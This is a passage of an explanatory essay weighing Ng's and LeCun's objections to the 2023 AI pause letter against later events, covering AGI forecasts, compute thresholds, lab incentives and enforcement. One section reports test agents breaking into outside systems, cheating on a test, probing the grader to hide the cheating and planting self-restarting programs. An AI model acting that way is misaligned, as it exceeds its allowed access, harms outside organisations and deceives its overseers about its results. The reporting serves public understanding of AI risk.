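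LeCun expected much greater harm from slowing research. He said the Catholic Church had feared that the printing press would destroy society, and that in a sense it did, by helping to bring about the Protestant movement and two centuries of religious wars. But it also spread science, rationalism and democracy, while the Ottoman Empire, he argued, stopped the press and became an intellectual backwater. However, Jewish and Armenian printers worked in Istanbul long before the first official Turkish press, and historians disagree about whether the sultans ever banned printing outright. Even if they did, a restriction that lasted for centuries is weak evidence about the effects of a proposed six-month pause.

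### Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for risky DNA experiments, as proof that researchers had paused before and benefited. It argued that such pauses can build trust between scientists and society and so speed up later progress, as it believed had happened in biotechnology.

Ng thought the conference had been a good idea but didn't set a good precedent for AI. Some of the DNA research involved monkey viruses, and a new disease could well have escaped from a laboratory and made people ill. He saw no comparable risk with AI. To escape, he said, an AI would first have to reach AGI, which would probably take decades, and then outsmart the billions of people who didn't want it to harm them. He called such an escape implausible for decades, maybe centuries.

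He was right that GPT-4 was not contagious, but his standard for what counts as escape was very high. A virus can escape a laboratory by getting past its precautions, without outsmarting humanity, and the scientists at Asilomar had agreed on those precautions.

### The forecasts against the record

Later evidence counts strongly against LeCun's claim that language models can't plan. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI agent into unfamiliar environments without instructions. The agent has to work out the goal, how the environment behaves and what to do. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

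Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September, OpenAI's agents settled whether the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down, a problem with a $1 million prize. A day earlier, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had posted proofs about related equations after working for most of a year with AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Ng's newsletter The Batch, reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their drafts. OpenAI ruled out any influence from the pair's prompts in the previous two months but did not comment on their earlier work, so some doubt remains about how independently the agents found the answer.

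Today's systems are more than the plain text predictors LeCun criticised in 2023, when he said that simply scaling them up would not produce human-level intelligence. Developers did need to add something, but they did so within three years and built it on top of language models. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, attributes progress to four things: training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning (training by reward), more computation while the model works on an answer, and software that lets it act as an agent. LeCun said at a conference in July 2026 that he still thinks language models are a dead end. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta and started his own company, AMI Labs, to build "world models", which are meant to understand their physical surroundings and predict what will happen next.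 Neither approach has yet produced a machine that learns everything a person can, so whether LeCun is right remains an open question.

Nobody can yet refute the forecast that AGI is decades away, but it looks much weaker than it did. Todd scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took between six and 18. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind expects AGI in two to three years. If that also takes three times as long as predicted, AGI would still arrive within nine years, though 18 months is a short record to extrapolate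 from.

Ng has not changed his position. In November 2025 he wrote in The Batch (2025) that AGI was "still decades away or longer" and that he wouldn't trust a leading model to choose his lunch by itself. He repeated the forecast in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. By AGI he means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, including learning to drive. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a test in which a judge designs several days of remote work, such as training for a call centre and then taking the calls. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

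Ng's test is a sensible measure of usefulness, and much stricter than some companies' standards. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", and the AGI Society complained that he hadn't defined the term. Without a shared definition, Ng and Huang could both be right. But Ng's test doesn't measure whether a system is dangerous, because a model can fail at call centre work and still break into computers.

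### Models that left their tests

The Batch lists several cases from 2026 in which models under test at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into the systems of outside organisations. Some of these intrusions relied on weak passwords, or on mistakes that had left a test connected to the internet. In the largest case, in July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test and set up programs there that restarted when someone deleted them.

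Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, and they went into Hugging Face to learn how the test's grader worked so that they could hide the cheating. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures the real issues. That is fair, since the agents were trying to pass a test, not take over. But Russell's argument never required AI systems to intend harm to humanity. The agents identified the intrusion as out of bounds and unethical, and went ahead anyway. OpenAI blamed training that had reinforced cheating, tasks the agents could not finish, and agents adopting goals from one another. LeCun had thought it very unlikely that people able to build highly capable systems would fail to give them good objectives, but OpenAI had already failed to do so with systems well short of superintelligence.

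LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about these incidents. He called them totally preventable and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test software. He has a good case on the sandboxes, but his claim that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them is wrong about Hugging Face, because nobody had asked them to break in. The incidents are also evidence against leaving research alone, since many of the models involved were unreleased and did their damage during testing.

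The Batch still prefers "better software engineering and safety practices" to a pause, especially for models in testing. Anthropic has since cut its internal tests off from the live internet until it can rely on its monitoring, and OpenAI says it has done the same for its riskier research. These containment rules are much like those from Asilomar, which Ng had admired but thought AI did not need.

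### The argument over extinction in 2026

The dispute intensified again that September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

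Ng called such warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said that the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, found imitation among the people posting warnings but no coordinated campaign. In December 2023, Ng had told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. Hubinger's figure is at least a million times higher and covers only a decade. The test incidents cannot settle a disagreement that large, because they show that companies can lose control of agents temporarily but not that the loss could be permanent.

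LeCun has conceded some points about what the models can do, but he still opposes slowing down. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. In 2023 he had used the jet engine to argue that it was too early to discuss safety. Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that he returned to the comparison in Seoul, saying that developing AI is safer than building a jet, provided that people set appropriate safety standards.

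## Whether a pause could have been enforced

Ng thought the pause letter's main demand was unworkable as well as unwise. Critics argued that FLI had not defined the limit, that competing labs would not stop voluntarily, that rivals abroad would gain, and that government enforcement would be worse than no pause. Bill Gates said he didn't understand who could stop or whether every country would agree to stop (Rigby, 2023). In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused the organisers of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

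### "More powerful than GPT-4"

Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at an MIT event in April 2023 that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Both criticisms have merit, because a new model might be better than GPT-4 at mathematics but worse at translation, and nobody can test a model before training it. A limit on training therefore has to be based on something a lab can measure in advance.

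In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute suggested a threshold of training compute, though it didn't name a figure.

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula: 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

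6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Act puts extra duties on the developer of such a model. The model in the example falls below that threshold and would have to be trained on about 24 trillion tokens to reach it.

A limit based on GPT-4's training computation would have been hard to apply in March 2023 because OpenAI had not disclosed that figure. Other labs could calculate their own totals but had no official number to compare them with. Some of the technical detail that Altman said the letter lacked would therefore have had to come from OpenAI. FLI could have avoided the problem by choosing a round number as the threshold, as the EU later did.

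A fixed compute limit also becomes less effective as methods improve. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, roughly matched the example above. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site for blind comparisons of models, rated it about as highly as the original GPT-4, which by outside estimates took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A limit set at GPT-4's training compute would not have stopped Meta's model. Developers can also improve a finished model with a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning, or by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold or add tests of what models can do.

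### Two labs

Ng said in the April broadcast that asking labs to slow down did not seem "practical or implementable" when companies and countries were competing. To see why, suppose that labs A and B must each decide whether to pause or keep training, and that each lab's outcome is scored from 0 to 4. The table gives A's score first.

| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
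| **A trains** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose whether to pause or train. If B pauses, A scores 4 by training and 3 by pausing. If B trains, A scores 1 by training and 0 by pausing. A does better by training in both cases, and so does B. Both labs therefore train and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause doesn't solve it, because each lab gains by breaking the promise whatever the other does.

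A penalty can deter labs from training during a pause if cheating is likely to be detected. Suppose a lab that trains has a probability *p* of being caught and loses 2 points if it is. Training now scores 4 − 2*p* on average if the other lab pauses and 1 − 2*p* if it doesn't. Pausing is the better choice in both cases once *p* is above one half. With a smaller penalty, inspectors would have to catch cheats more often. FLI had asked for a "public and verifiable" pause, but Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* pointed out that FLI did not say how anyone could verify one.

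FLI expected that a public commitment by all the labs would ease the pressure on each. Its reply that six months was too short for others to catch up was probably right about OpenAI. Altman said the company had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, and Google and Anthropic did not release comparable models until early 2024. OpenAI could have paused alone and kept some of its lead. But this makes pausing alone less of a disadvantage only for the leader, and a lab in second place would still have gained six months by carrying on.

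Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that OpenAI and Google would not lose their leads. He also expected very little effect on the pace of progress, since the companies could keep gathering data for their next models. He valued the pause mainly as a symbol and a precedent. FLI accepted that its wider governance proposals would take longer than six months.

### China

Eric Schmidt, Google's former CEO, opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China", though he thought people might be understating the dangers of AI (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). He wanted the industry to agree on its own guardrails because he thought few people in government understood the technology and the government's response would be "clumsy". He also feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies rushed out products they didn't understand.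 Voluntary guardrails are a weak remedy for that, because a company that ignores them gains an advantage.

China was not close behind in the spring of 2023. Baidu lost $3 billion in market value after its newly launched chatbot, Ernie Bot, disappointed investors. In September, Aguirre argued that China's approval process for chatbots proved that governments could slow down AI if they wanted to. But his example concerned product releases, and a company waiting for approval can keep training its next model.

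Schmidt's objection has become stronger since then. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as closing the gap with American ones, so six months would now be a larger share of the American lead. But his objection applies only to a pause by American companies alone, and FLI had asked for one that included "all key actors".

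### What governments can switch off

Ng objected to FLI's fallback proposal of a government moratorium because it would have governments "pause emerging technologies they don't understand", according to Fortune (2023). Brookings, a Washington think tank, also opposed a government-imposed moratorium, though it accepted that companies and universities may choose their own pace.

Ng said that a pause could not be implemented, but he also reassured people that governments could quickly have servers shut down. If governments can do that, they have at least some of the power a moratorium would need. The two claims are compatible only if his real objection is that governments should not stop research, and most of what he said about governments does argue that intervening would be bad policy rather than impossible.

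Halting a known service is also different in practice from detecting a hidden training run. The United States showed in June 2026 that a government can halt a service. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, DW reported. Anthropic blocked everyone's access to be sure of complying, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later.

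The episode also somewhat supports Ng's low opinion of government intervention. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the Trump administration as restricting and releasing models with few rules and little transparency. An order aimed at foreigners cut off American customers too.

Customers don't use a model while it is being trained, so they wouldn't notice a training run that broke the pause. The buildings that house the largest runs are hard to hide from inspectors, because these runs occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks and use a great deal of electricity. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing, because the same hardware can train a new model or answer users' questions with an old one. In reinforcement learning, a model also spends much of its time producing answers, which looks like ordinary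 service. A developer might also spread a run over several sites. Ng's server shutdown would work as a safeguard only if officials knew which servers to shut down, which would require something like the tracking of large computing resources that FLI had proposed.

### What the signatories expected

Many signatories shared the critics' doubts. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 people, and others answered through online forms.

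Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Many signed to get attention from the public or from regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others hoped to help the developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, while the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers doubted that the companies trusted one another enough to stop.

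The sample is small and self-selected, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. Three-quarters of the emails led to no contribution, and FLI had personally approached many of the early signatories, who may have differed from the tens of thousands who signed later. The interviews took place some weeks after the letter came out, when the labs were clearly carrying on, so some people may have remembered their hopes as lower than they had been.

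Even so, Hoffman's charge of virtue signalling seems too harsh in light of the interviews. The signatories wanted to pressure regulators and companies, and a demand can do that even if it isn't met. But Vardi and others had signed a demand for an immediate pause that they didn't expect or fully support, and critics could reasonably take it literally.

### What the labs did

No agreed pause followed. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, said he would not comply and preferred regulation. At the MIT event in April, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time." OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

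Altman made the remark to correct an early draft of the letter, not to agree to a pause, and he made no promise about other models. OpenAI may well have gone six months without starting a training run that FLI would have wanted to stop, but it would have done so for its own reasons, and no outsider could have confirmed it. In May 2023 Altman signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, but it did not call on any company to stop anything. Fortune (2023) noted that the statement was 22 words long and hardly more nuanced than the letter he had criticised.

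Tegmark still counted the letter a success because it had made concern about AI respectable, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*. He still wanted a pause and blamed competition for the lack of one. By September 2023, Aguirre had begun to talk of "slowing down" AI and placed his hopes in the coming British summit. By the letter's first anniversary, he had concluded that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside". He thus agreed with Ng that labs would not stop voluntarily, but drew the opposite conclusion about governments.

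### Delays and proposals in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that competitive pressure kept each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes the full text.

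Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. It would not stop alone, and it wanted several leading labs in several countries to stop on the same terms, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). In a passage quoted by Lawfare, it argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals who jointly hold back better products may look like a cartel. In September, lawmakers asked all frontier labs to negotiate a joint framework for pacing that third parties could verify, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

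In August, OpenAI paused part of its model development because it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety framework. Anthropic said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) concluded that "neither is stopping". Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

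These delays weaken the claim that commercial pressure makes any restraint impossible. But OpenAI set its own terms and decided when it had met them, and its rivals did not have to wait, so they were not the joint, verifiable pause that FLI wanted.

The strongest enforcement powers now in force are European. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). These powers would make it costly for a company that wants European customers to ignore a European order, but they do not ban training above 10²⁵ operations. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption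 also covers testing unreleased models. LeCun wanted the law to distinguish between research and products in much the same way, and a pause in training would restrict research.

Research on verification still consists mostly of proposals. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicated project to develop ways of checking compliance with international limits on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to cap training compute, track AI chips and check how they are used. The paper also proposes restrictions on research, because better methods would let developers build dangerous systems below the cap. It expects that such an agreement might have to last for decades, far longer than the six-month pause FLI called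 for.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that he gave no details, while China's account said AI should remain "always under human control". Neither statement commits a lab in either country to stop a training run.
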